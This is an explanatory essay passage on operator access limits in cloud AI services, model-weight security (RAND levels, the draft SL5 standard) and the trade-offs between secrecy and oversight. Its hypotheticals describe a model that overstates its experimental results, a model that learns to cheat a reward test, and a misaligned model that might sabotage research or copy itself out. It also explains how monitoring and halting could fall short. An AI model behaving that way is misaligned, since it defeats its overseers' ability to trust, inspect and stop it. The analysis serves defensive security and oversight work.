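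An organisation can still limit how much one emergency request exposes. The unconscious woman's doctor needs her record for a few hours, but he doesn't need to copy every other patient's. The hospital can make emergency access open one record at a time and always require a second person's approval for bulk copying. A dishonest doctor could still do irreversible harm to the patients whose records he opens, but he couldn't copy the whole database on his own.

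## Cloud AI services that shut out their own operators

A hospital lets doctors exceed their normal access limits and reviews the log afterwards, but some companies that run large cloud services give their engineers much less freedom. Google lets them change live systems by hand only in emergencies. Amazon, Apple and Meta have built servers whose contents no employee is supposed to be able to read, even in an emergency. Some of these servers now run AI models, so the engineers responsible for a model can't see its answers.

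### Google's rule against changes by hand

Google's Zero Touch Prod rule allows a change to production ("prod"), the live systems that serve users, only if automation makes it, software checks it beforehand, or an engineer makes it through audited emergency access. Google describes Zero Touch Prod in its book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020).

Engineers once logged in to a server and typed commands. In the book's example, an engineer who wants to stop a program sends the command to an intermediary called the Tool Proxy instead. The proxy logs the request, checks that the engineer belongs to a permitted group, waits for a designated colleague to approve it, and then runs the command. Other checks can space out restarts or block commands to stop a service that still has users.

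The rule guards against mistakes as well as malice. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, describes someone who means to shut down an idle group of machines but mistypes its name or uses the wrong window. The speakers suppose that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake. A team of 14 then has a 1.4% chance of at least one such outage, but the 1,400 engineers who look after 100 services have a chance of more than 75%. The arithmetic is the same as for corrupt custodians, and a second person helps here too. If an approver caught four out of five mistakes, the chance for all 1,400 would fall to about 24%.

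Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages the company evaluated. To get this figure, staff decided which kinds of outage the rule might affect, applied those criteria to a sample of outage reports and extrapolated to the rest. Czapiński and Wolafka add that the expected savings were much larger than the cost of adopting the rule.

This is good evidence that removing people can also remove errors, but the figure probably overstates the net benefit. The book gives it as a share of all outages Google evaluated, whereas the talk refers to "all outages in scope", which may be fewer. Neither mentions subtracting the outages that automation causes, like Cloudflare's in February 2026. Czapiński and Wolafka accept that automation makes mistakes but argue that these are easier to fix, because engineers have to correct a program only once, while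 new people keep joining a team.

Requiring approval to stop a program makes sense when the most common accident is stopping the wrong one, but it means an engineer who needs to halt a misbehaving program at night has to wait for a colleague or use emergency access. If the approval service is down, the engineer can ask to act alone and give a reason, and this request should alert security staff. If the proxy is down, engineers can request temporary direct access. Czapiński and Wolafka also suggest tracking how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. Norwegian hospitals could have used this measure as a warning.

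Google's engineers can still look at users' data through a proxy if someone approves. Amazon removed that possibility from its servers.

### Amazon's servers without a login

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other organisations. AWS says that no one can log in to the underlying machine on its Nitro servers or read the memory a customer is using. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data.

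AWS acknowledges that this makes some repairs harder. In rare cases its staff can't debug a subtle fault where it occurs, so they work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. AWS calls this "less convenient" and says it therefore has to test its systems more thoroughly before release. It doesn't report how often this happens or how long it takes.

AWS reports that the British security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and "found no gaps" that would compromise these claims. The review covered the architecture, so it is weaker evidence about bugs in the code. AWS (2026) has also written the limits on its operators into its service terms, which gives customers a legal claim if AWS breaks them.

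Nitro shuts out only Amazon. A company that rents a Nitro machine can still log in to its own part, read its logs and see what its software is doing. With the AI services that Apple and others have built for consumers, the company that runs the model is shut out too, and each user sees only their own exchanges.

### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the model on a phone or laptop. End-to-end encryption, which protects a message from everyone except its sender and recipient, can't keep these requests private on its own, because the model has to read a request to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out a design in which the server can read the request but Apple's staff can't.

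When a user makes such a request, the phone first finds servers that are ready to handle it. It checks each server's attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. The proof includes a fingerprint of the software, called a measurement, which the phone compares with a public log of Apple's releases. The phone sends the request only if the fingerprint is in the log, and encrypts it so that only the servers it has checked can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it.

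The server runs only software that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while the machine is running, so an employee can't install a program that copies requests. Apple also left out debugging tools, general-purpose logging, and the remote shell, which lets administrators type commands on a distant machine. Only specific measurements and log entries that Apple has reviewed in advance can leave the server.

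After sending the answer, the server deletes the user's data. It also encrypts its disk with a random key that it discards at each restart, so anything left there by accident becomes unreadable.

Attestation proves what software a machine runs, but an attacker might still tamper with the hardware. Apple therefore photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it and checks the machine again at the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process. Apple also publishes the software within 90 days of logging it, and its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. *PCC* (2024), an early critique by the security firm Trail of Bits, judged the design far better than many others.

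In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the privacy requirements are the same, and Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Apple and Google also built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the sealed system so that outsiders can examine it, according to Google Cloud.

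Deleting everything after each request has become harder as the service does more. A 2026 table of contents for Apple's security guide, captured by ConductAtlas, lists an agent for longer conversations with "bounded cross-request state", which means the server can keep some information between requests, within limits.

### Similar services from Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It supplies suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summarises recordings, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Operators have no shell access to the AI chips, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). NCC Group, which reviewed the system, found that the timing of traffic through one component could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. Google considered this a low risk because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group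 (2025) also noted limits to its coverage of several components, including crash dumps, the records a program leaves when it fails, which can contain whatever the program had in memory. At launch, users had to rely largely on this outside review, and Google planned to add further attestation.

Meta's version, Private Processing, lets WhatsApp users get summaries and writing help without showing their messages to Meta. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), last updated in October 2026, explains the attestation in detail. The phone sends the server a random number that it has not used before, called a nonce. In simplified form, the server's chip then returns

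$$\text{report} = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(\text{software}),\ H(\text{public key}),\ H(\text{nonce})\big),$$

where *H* is a function that turns data into a short fingerprint. The signature shows that the report came from a genuine chip. The public key ties the report to this connection, and the nonce shows that it is new.

A mistake in any of these checks can break the privacy promise. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a pre-launch audit, eight of them high-severity. One of the eight was a lack of any guarantee that an attestation was fresh, which might let an attacker reuse an old one. Several of the flaws compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, and Meta has patched them, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

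*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, examines the design principles and risks of cloud AI services that shut out their own operators. The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It also predicts that sealed hardware will help protect model weights from theft.

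### What operators can still do

Operators can still halt a sealed service. The hardware keeps data secret but doesn't guarantee that the machine stays on, so staff can turn off the power, stop sending it requests or withdraw the keys and certificates that users' devices need. Meta's paper treats this as a remaining weakness, because an attacker who controls the host machine can also make the service unavailable, but the ability to halt the service is useful to people who need to stop a harmful model. Apple could withdraw its approval of the software running in Google's data centres, and Google could presumably cut the power.

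Operators can also correct the service by releasing new signed software. Meta updates the base software weekly. It starts new virtual machines with the new version, sends new traffic to them and shuts down the old ones. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on the service explains that every release needs an entry in a public log, which Cloudflare keeps for Meta. Some changes may be quicker, since Apple's guide lists settings that operators can change while a server is running.

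The log makes secret changes harder, but it also prevents Meta from releasing a fix without a signature from Cloudflare. If Cloudflare's signing service were down, Meta could halt a faulty model but not replace it. The AI service could also stop without anyone choosing to stop it, because WhatsApp accepts a server only if it presents a signed list of withdrawn software, and each signature expires after 24 hours. A three-hour outage like Cloudflare's in November 2025 should cause no trouble, but if the signing service were down for more than a day, no phone would be able to connect.

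Inspection is far more limited. Meta's engineers can see processor use, memory use, and error counts. They can also read approved log lines and run a small set of diagnostic commands, some of them rate-limited so that nobody can use them to reconstruct users' data. While a virtual machine is starting up, before it can receive requests, they can read all its logs. Once it begins to serve users, they can't read the requests or the answers.

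The one exception is web search. If a user has it turned on, the model can send queries out of the sealed system in plain text. Meta limits these to 100 characters each and five per prompt, and doesn't attach the user's identity. The queries might occasionally reveal that a model is behaving strangely, though that isn't their purpose.

### A harmful model inside the sealed system

Suppose Meta releases a model that summarises WhatsApp messages but occasionally leaves out the word "not". A mother writes to the babysitter, "Do not give her the blue tablets", and the summary says to give them. Meta's published design gives a fairly good idea of how the company would respond.

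Meta's monitoring would show nothing unusual, because the model would return its summaries on time and without technical errors. A classifier, a second model that looks for dangerous content, might block the summary. But Meta designed the system so that staff can't learn a classifier's results, even by measuring the traffic to it. The first person to find out would probably be the babysitter, if she compared the summary with the original message.

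A WhatsApp user could complain to Meta about an AI response. WhatsApp lets users export a record of what they sent, what came back and which software handled it, but this feature is off by default. If the user had turned it on, engineers could use the record to identify the software version and run the same model on a test machine with the user's messages. Otherwise, the user might have only a screenshot, and the engineers would have to work out which version had produced the response.

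Engineers could act quickly once they had confirmed the fault. The times below for rejecting the faulty model come from Meta's paper, and the others are estimates.

| Response | What Meta would do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the feature | Stop sending requests to the model | Probably minutes |
| Restore the previous model | Start new virtual machines with a model already in the log | Probably hours |
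| Make phones reject the faulty model | Add it to the list of withdrawn software | New list within 3 hours, old lists invalid within 24 |
| Release a corrected model | Retrain it, test it and log the new version | Probably days or weeks |

Learning of the fault could take Meta much longer than stopping it. Suppose the service produces a million summaries a day, ten of them dangerous, and users notice one in five of the dangerous ones and report one in ten of those they notice. Meta would then receive a report about once every five days, after roughly 50 dangerous summaries, and would have to pick it out from all the other complaints.

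### The case for shutting operators out

Apple mainly argues that promises about privileged access are hard to enforce. During an outage, administrators of an ordinary cloud service can usually log in to live servers, and Apple considers it "exceptionally difficult" to limit what they do there. An administrator backing up data might accidentally copy private requests. Criminals also steal administrators' passwords because they give such broad access. Removing this access entirely prevents both its misuse and its theft.

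Meta wants to let people use AI on their messages while keeping the level of privacy that end-to-end encryption gives them. Without a sealed system, users would have to show those messages to Meta or give up features that need a large model. According to the LessWrong essay, a provider also can't hand over requests it can't read, even under a subpoena.

The comparison with hospitals helps explain why these companies don't permit access first and review it later. A single server may handle requests from many people, so one wrongful login could do much more harm than opening one patient's record. Refusing access also does less harm than it would in a hospital, because an engineer who can't read a request can still turn off the summaries, and people can read their messages themselves.

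That reasoning is convincing for summaries and writing suggestions. It weakens as people depend more on a service, because halting it does more harm and operators have more reason to diagnose a fault while the service keeps running.

### Abuse and faults that nobody sees

The main objection to sealed services is that their operators can't easily see when people misuse a model or when the model misbehaves. On an ordinary service, staff can read suspicious exchanges, link several to the same account and close that account. Meta's system gives each user an anonymous credential, which shows that a request comes from a real WhatsApp app without showing whose it is. The credential works only a limited number of times, which can slow down an abuser but doesn't let staff identify them.

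Someone could also split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. WhatsApp sends the earlier part of a conversation with each new request, so a classifier can check the whole conversation. But the server keeps no record of other conversations, so if the requests were spread across several, neither the classifier nor the staff could connect them.

This matters little while people mostly ask for summaries, but it will matter more if the same designs serve models that can write software, use tools or give advanced scientific help, because one determined abuser can do far more damage with those. Apple's 2026 expansion to tools and complex reasoning is a step in that direction.

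#### Monitoring inside the sealed system

One reply is to have software do the monitoring. A classifier inside the sealed system can read every request and block dangerous answers without showing them to anyone. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, discusses such monitoring. It points out that the approach is practical because newer sealed hardware can run ordinary programs. Using a purely mathematical proof instead to show which model produced an answer would slow the model by several orders of magnitude.

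A classifier can block what it recognises, but operators also need to learn about new problems. They could let the system report only the daily number of blocked answers, which would reveal almost nothing about any one user. Whether that is enough depends on how common the problem is.

In the example of the faulty summaries, suppose the classifier catches half of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags one harmless summary in every thousand. On a normal day it flags about 1,000 summaries. With ten dangerous summaries a day, it flags about 1,005. The total would vary by around 32 from day to day by chance, so nobody would notice the extra five. But if staff could read the flagged summaries, they would probably find the fault on the first day. If the fault instead affected one summary in a thousand, the total would rise to about 1,500, which would be enough to raise an alarm even if nobody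 could read the summaries.

Counting therefore works well for common faults, but rare and serious ones usually require someone to read an example. Staff can find some of these before release by testing the model outside the sealed system. They can run as many invented messages through it as they like, because the seal protects users' requests but doesn't restrict developers' access to the model. Faults that appear only in unusual real conversations are harder to find this way.

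#### Reports from users

Users can supply some of the missing examples. The phone could show a prompt asking permission to send a flagged exchange to the company, which would keep the promise that nothing leaves the phone without the user's consent. The prompt would be particularly useful for an accidental fault like the missing "not", because the user would want it fixed and might never have noticed it otherwise.

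People who are misusing the service would refuse. Someone who has become dependent on a model, or whom it has persuaded of something false, might see nothing to report. User reports therefore reveal bad answers that annoy people much more reliably than harmful answers that please them.

#### Public software logs

Public logs let outsiders check that a company is running the software it published, without relying on the company's staff. If Apple or Meta added a program that copied messages, it would have to put the program in the log, where researchers might find it. The same would apply to a corrupt employee, who couldn't secretly change the software for only one user.

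But they give much better evidence about privacy than about how a model behaves. Researchers can search a program for a line that sends data elsewhere, but nobody can reliably predict a large model's answers by reading its weights. Meta also keeps its models and their standing instructions private and logs only their fingerprints, so an outsider can show that the model changed on a certain day but can't test the new one directly.

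The same secrecy complicates monitoring inside the system. If Meta published its classifiers, abusers could test requests on their own copies until some got through, but if it keeps them private, users can't check what the classifiers detect. A classifier meant to detect instructions for making weapons could also detect political dissent. A classifier that can only block answers can at worst censor them, but one that could also report exchanges to staff would be a means of surveillance. The log would show that the reporting channel existed, but not which conversations would trigger it.

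## Restricting access to model weights at frontier AI companies

Companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models, have reason to keep most of their staff away from the models' weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Restricting access protects a dangerous model from theft, but it also makes the model harder to study, because researchers need the weights to look inside it and find out why it behaves as it does.

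### Why a company can't take back stolen weights

Plans to protect model weights usually start from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies.

A company spends heavily on computing power, data and research to produce a model's weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

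A company can close the account of a customer who misuses its model online, but it has no such power over a copy on someone else's machines. A thief can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and nobody at the company can inspect, halt or correct it. Because theft permanently removes the company's ability to intervene in that copy, securing the weights and preserving the ability to intervene are partly the same goal. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

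### How RAND would cut access

RAND describes five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professional hackers who make only a moderate effort. Neither level covers insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2. Stricter limits on staff begin at level 3.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of limits on staff |
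|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | At most 100 people can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 can work on them directly in an isolated network, and 20 can copy them |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Changes to the code that controls access to the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that several people can see and block them |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone, and nobody can recover a lost key |

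Level 3 also replaces standing access with permissions that expire unless renewed. Security staff review sensitive actions in advance, and RAND accepts that this may cause a significant delay.

RAND said companies could immediately reduce the number of people with access to the weights. As with the NSA's administrators, a smaller group is less likely to include someone corrupt.

RAND's experts disagreed about how far companies should reduce the number of people with access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to something like the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that companies can avoid much of this conflict by letting people use the weights without being able to copy them.

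One RAND proposal lets approved researchers run any code on a secure server that limits how much data they can take out. In RAND's example, each researcher gets one gigabyte of output a month, and there are at most 50 accounts. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their stored size, because compressed or partial copies may still work well. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, which a single corrupt researcher would need more than eight years to extract and all 50 working together would need two months. The limit is very effective against a lone insider, and it still lets honest researchers run experiments that nobody planned in advance.

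Restricting access to the weights still makes models harder to inspect. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside them, gives users full access to the weights. A company at level 3 has to rebuild those tools or confine them to an isolated room.

Stopping a model is different from accessing its weights. RAND's list of sensitive interactions includes reading the weights and editing the code that protects them, but not stopping the model. A company could let 500 people switch the model off while letting only 20 copy the weights.

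At level 5, RAND favours security over repair whenever the two conflict. Engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault. If someone loses a key, the data it protects are lost, because there is no other way to request access, even in an emergency. RAND's report covers only theft, not how to keep models available and free from tampering, so it is a poor guide to how much repair a company can safely give up.

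### Company measures and recent breaches

Companies have adopted some of these ideas. By 2023, Meta had committed to limiting access to its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function requires" it, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, uses RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

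Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and work computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These measures resemble parts of RAND's level 3. In the same month, however, Anthropic revised its policy so that its own level 3 standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, although the people who already work with the weights are the best placed to steal them.

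On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the engineer was trying to record conversations, which restricting access to weights would not protect.

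The other incident came from outside. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

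Neither case shows that anyone came close to stealing weights. The Anthropic intrusion is mild evidence that separating weights from ordinary business systems helps protect them, although Cathedral may not have been trying to reach the weights. Both cases suggest that information about how a company builds its models, which people discuss in meetings and messages, is easier to get than the models themselves.

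### The draft SL5 standard

RAND judged level 5 impossible to reach in 2024. The most detailed plan for getting there is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft (version 0.1) by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and to implement it within six months of deciding to. The draft lists senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors, with a note that this doesn't mean they endorse everything in it.

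The imagined attacker is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The main user would be a company whose AI models can do nearly all of its research. Such a company would depend less on selling access to its best model, so it could cut that model off from the internet.

The design places "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the protected models, inside a larger air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. The larger network can link several sites through encrypted lines, but every terminal must be in a "Red Zone", a shielded room with guarded entrances and no phones or wireless devices. Each enclave stays within a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it, so an intruder who defeated every other defence would still need an impractically long time to get the weights out.

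Only code that the company has tested and signed can run in an enclave. The AI chips check the signature, and an administrator with full control of the computer that houses a chip can't override the check or read the chip's protected memory. Nobody may open an interactive coding session, in which a programmer chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one.

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Staff at the lowest level have basic access and undergo standard checks. At level 3 they must report foreign contacts, and at level 4 they must give notice of travel. Level 5 is for custodians of the weights, who accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must also approve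 operations on the weights.

Under the two-person rule, a company can have enough custodians overall but too few at each site to respond reliably in an emergency. Suppose a company has twelve custodians, each reachable 60% of the time, and an urgent repair needs two of them in the room. If all twelve work at one site, fewer than two are reachable in about one emergency in 3,000. If the company divides them equally among three sites, this happens in 18% of emergencies at any given site.

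### How a researcher would investigate a suspicious model

Suppose a protected model designs experiments for the company, and a researcher at sensitivity level 3 who is not a custodian notices that the model reports better results than the logs support.

She can't log in from home, so she first has to go to a Red Zone, escorted by a custodian. From a terminal there she can question the model and read the records of its experiments. Those experiments run outside the enclave, in confined environments where code can start without full human review. Programs she writes there can also start without full review, so she can quickly build a test that sends the model hundreds of questions.

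To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's "thinking tokens", the reasoning it writes before it answers, before the response leaves the enclave. Researchers would often look for signs of deception in that reasoning. The company could store it inside the enclave, but the draft does not require this.

#### Looking inside the model

If the answers don't settle the matter, she will want to examine the model's internal activity, which requires direct access to the weights. The draft places interpretability work inside the enclave, so her code has to pass testing and be signed before it can run there. She can try it on a less capable model outside, which should catch most bugs. But investigators tend to work in small steps, using each result to choose the next question, and each new program has to wait for approval. The draft sets no deadline for approval and has no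 faster procedure for urgent cases.

She can't avoid the wait by taking the raw data out. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, a full recording takes two megabytes per token. RAND's example of a level 5 limit is 50 gigabytes a month for an entire isolated network, which would cover recordings for about 19,000 words if nobody else used any of it. She therefore has to decide what to measure before she sees the data, and let signed code summarise it inside the network.

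#### Running an unplanned test

A colleague at a university has collected prompts that expose this kind of cheating. All outside data must wait in a separate staging area while software screens it for attacks on AI models, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Test data is screened whatever its purpose, so a good set of trick prompts will probably be quarantined until a person decides whether to let it through.

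The draft gives human reviewers that power, so the test isn't forbidden. She could also write similar prompts herself inside the network. It would help to have reviewers who know that safety tests sometimes need hostile-looking material.

#### Halting and correcting the model

By now she thinks the model should be halted. The draft has no rule on who may halt a model or how. It leaves each company to decide which commands need two people, "with emphasis on operations involving covered models", its term for the models it protects. A company that read this broadly would require a custodian and a second person to agree before anyone could halt the model. A narrower reading would let her halt it alone.

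The draft repeats NIST's caution about requiring two people in an emergency but doesn't discuss how it applies to AI. If copies of the model run in several enclaves, the order to stop also has to reach each one, because the enclaves have no direct network connection to one another.

Correcting the model would mean retraining it or restoring an earlier version. Both operate on the weights, so they need a custodian's participation and signed code. Those checks are easier to justify, because someone who can quietly retrain a model can also sabotage it.

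Letting any one researcher halt the model would do little to help a thief, because the order goes into the enclave and carries no data out. The main risk is sabotage, since rival states, according to the draft, will probably want to disrupt a company's research as well as steal it. But wrongly halting a research model would usually set work back by hours, and the company could withdraw the saboteur's access before restarting it. The case for letting one person stop the system but requiring two to change it therefore seems stronger here than for many services the public depends on. It would be weaker if the model were running something that can't safely stop.

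### What the draft leaves to other documents

An omission from version 0.1 is not necessarily a decision against the measure, because this version covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. A company can write a shutdown procedure much faster than it can build a shielded data centre.

The draft also supplements existing rules. It selects controls from ten families in the NIST catalogue, but not from the separate families for incident response and contingency planning. The finished standard, however, is supposed to build on a US Defense Department baseline for secret data. That baseline includes FedRAMP High, the government's strictest general baseline for cloud services, which covers both subjects. The draft itself refers to NIST's control on handling incidents and requires a team for insider cases. The detailed rules for the five staff levels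 are in a separate framework, which would be a natural place to name the people who may act in an emergency.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out. They argue that defences against it largely overlap with defences against states, and they leave measures specific to it for later versions. The defences do overlap for copying, because a limit on outgoing data works the same way whoever is sending it. The defence against a model that stays inside the enclave and deliberately does its job badly is someone who can examine it and stop it, since escorts and shielded walls don't prevent that kind of sabotage.

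The draft also names availability as a goal, alongside secrecy and protection from tampering, which is a change of emphasis from RAND's level 5. Availability usually means that the system keeps running for the people who need it, so halting a model reduces availability. A company could fully meet this goal and still have no good way to switch a model off.

The standard contains no provision for emergency access. It has a rule for suspending a suspicious employee's access but no rule for suspending a suspicious model. The encryption devices that link sites "fail closed", meaning that if one breaks, the connection stops. The standard leaves open what backup to provide, and until that is settled, a broken device could cut off a team at one site from a model at another.

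Strict secrecy rules can still allow exceptions for emergencies. New Zealand's security manual for government systems, published by the country's signals intelligence agency (GCSB, 2025), normally requires users to hold a suitable clearance or other authorisation, but it also recognises access granted under separate emergency rules. An AI company could similarly decide in advance which uncleared experts it would admit under escort in a crisis, and what they could see.

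*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an online post addressed to heads of security, recommends preparing for an air-gapped network by monitoring, with consent, which internet domains employees use. For six months before building the network, a company could also record every occasion on which someone inspected, paused or repaired a model outside the normal process. It would then know which of those actions the network had to allow.

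### Secrecy and the people who might object

The draft SL5 standard mainly protects weights, which are large files in known places. Much of what makes a frontier model possible is smaller and harder to contain, such as the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one of these techniques.

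Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing secret work so that each person knows only part of it. They define five levels to match those for weights. At level 2, teams avoid sharing sensitive research with people who don't need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with code words and separate confidentiality agreements. At level 4, the operating system keeps compartments apart, so that even an administrator in one can't read files in another or attach a debugging tool to its programs. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, without exception, even when systems are down.

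Compartments are a strong defence against a spy, who would get only one piece, but they also make it much harder to diagnose a fault that involves two pieces. If one team trains a model to write code and another builds the test that rewards it, each may find nothing wrong with its own work while the model learns to cheat the test. Two FBI-linked offices had a similar problem, even without compartments, when each thought the other was watching Nidal Hasan.

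#### The argument for tighter security

Those who favour tighter security worry that a company's caution achieves nothing if someone can steal its model, since the thief may have no safety team. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says, "A safe future routes through strong security and containment". The group thinks that, on the present course, companies will probably have automated AI research before they have level 5 security. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the US think tank IFP, adds that market forces alone won't solve the problem, even though companies want to protect their intellectual property.

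Theft could also weaken safety at the company whose model was stolen. If a rival has the same model, managers have less reason to spend three months investigating a strange result. Good security can therefore give people at the company more time to intervene.

#### The argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. He worries that secret development would leave a small group to judge whether such a system is safe and to decide what to do with it. Fewer people would be able to notice a mistake or object to a misuse of power.

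Limiting how many people know about a project can greatly reduce the chance that someone notices a mistake. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of spotting a particular flaw and speaking up. With 100 people, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. With 20, it falls to 33%. This supports Kokotajlo's position, but it assumes that everyone is equally good at finding flaws. If the company picks its 20 best experts and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one speaks up rises to 88%. However, experts chosen by the same managers may share blind spots, in which case adding more of them helps less than calculated here.

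When the problem is the managers' own conduct, a team's expertise does not make up for its small size. A few people who owe their access to the chief executive may recognise what is wrong and still keep quiet. As with the NSA's administrators after Snowden, having fewer insiders means fewer people who might betray the organisation, but also fewer who might expose its misconduct.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave some room for objection by including, from level 2 upward, a system for reporting wrongdoing and protecting those who report it. But level 4 adds surveillance of staff, reviews of what they publish and a duty to report relationships, and at level 5 some staff may have to live on site. Employees under those conditions have a formal right to complain but many reasons to be careful about using it. They can also report only what they know, which in a strict system is one compartment's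 work. Whistleblowing laws can protect their jobs but don't give them access to information from other compartments, so a reporting channel is useful only if someone who receives the reports has clearance to combine several of them.

RAND's earlier report goes further by covering reports made outside the company. At its level 4, staff have clear instructions for alerting an outside body, such as the FBI, if they suspect illegitimate access to the weights and a senior official is involved. Staff could use the same route to warn that managers are ignoring a dangerous model, provided that the recipient understood the warning.

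The two sides are partly arguing about different secrets. A thief wants the weights and the techniques behind them, while the people who might object need to know what the model can do, what went wrong in tests and who is allowed to use it. A company could keep the weights in an enclave and still tell all its researchers, or an outside auditor, that the model cheated on its experiments. Some conflict would remain, because rivals can learn which research to pursue from news of a powerful new ability. But Kokotajlo objects mostly to secrecy about capabilities, test failures and access, and the benefit of an enclave comes mostly from protecting the weights.

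#### The NSA's request about cryptography

In December 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic for something close to a compartment for their cryptography research. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government first. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the NSA wanted the companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

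In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and did not announce a pause.

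In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser replied that she supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

Her objection is strongest against the pause. Like stolen weights, a method of attack can't be recalled once it is out, so there is a good case for letting few people see the details while others replace the vulnerable systems. But a stolen model has to come from the company that trained it, whereas another laboratory can discover the same mathematics independently. If one does, a small team in the United States will have kept the secret mainly from the cryptographers who could have helped with the repair. How long the details should stay secret depends on how soon others are likely to find them, and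 the NSA and the two companies have not published an estimate.

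## AI agents that take over administrators' work

The conventional automation that General Alexander planned for the NSA follows fixed steps, so a program that restarts frozen servers needs permission only to restart servers. Organisations can now give an administrator's work to an AI agent, an AI model that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks with little supervision of each step. If someone asks an agent to find out why a website is slow and fix it, nobody knows in advance whether it will have to read logs, change a setting or delete old files, so it tends to get permission for all three, as a human administrator would.

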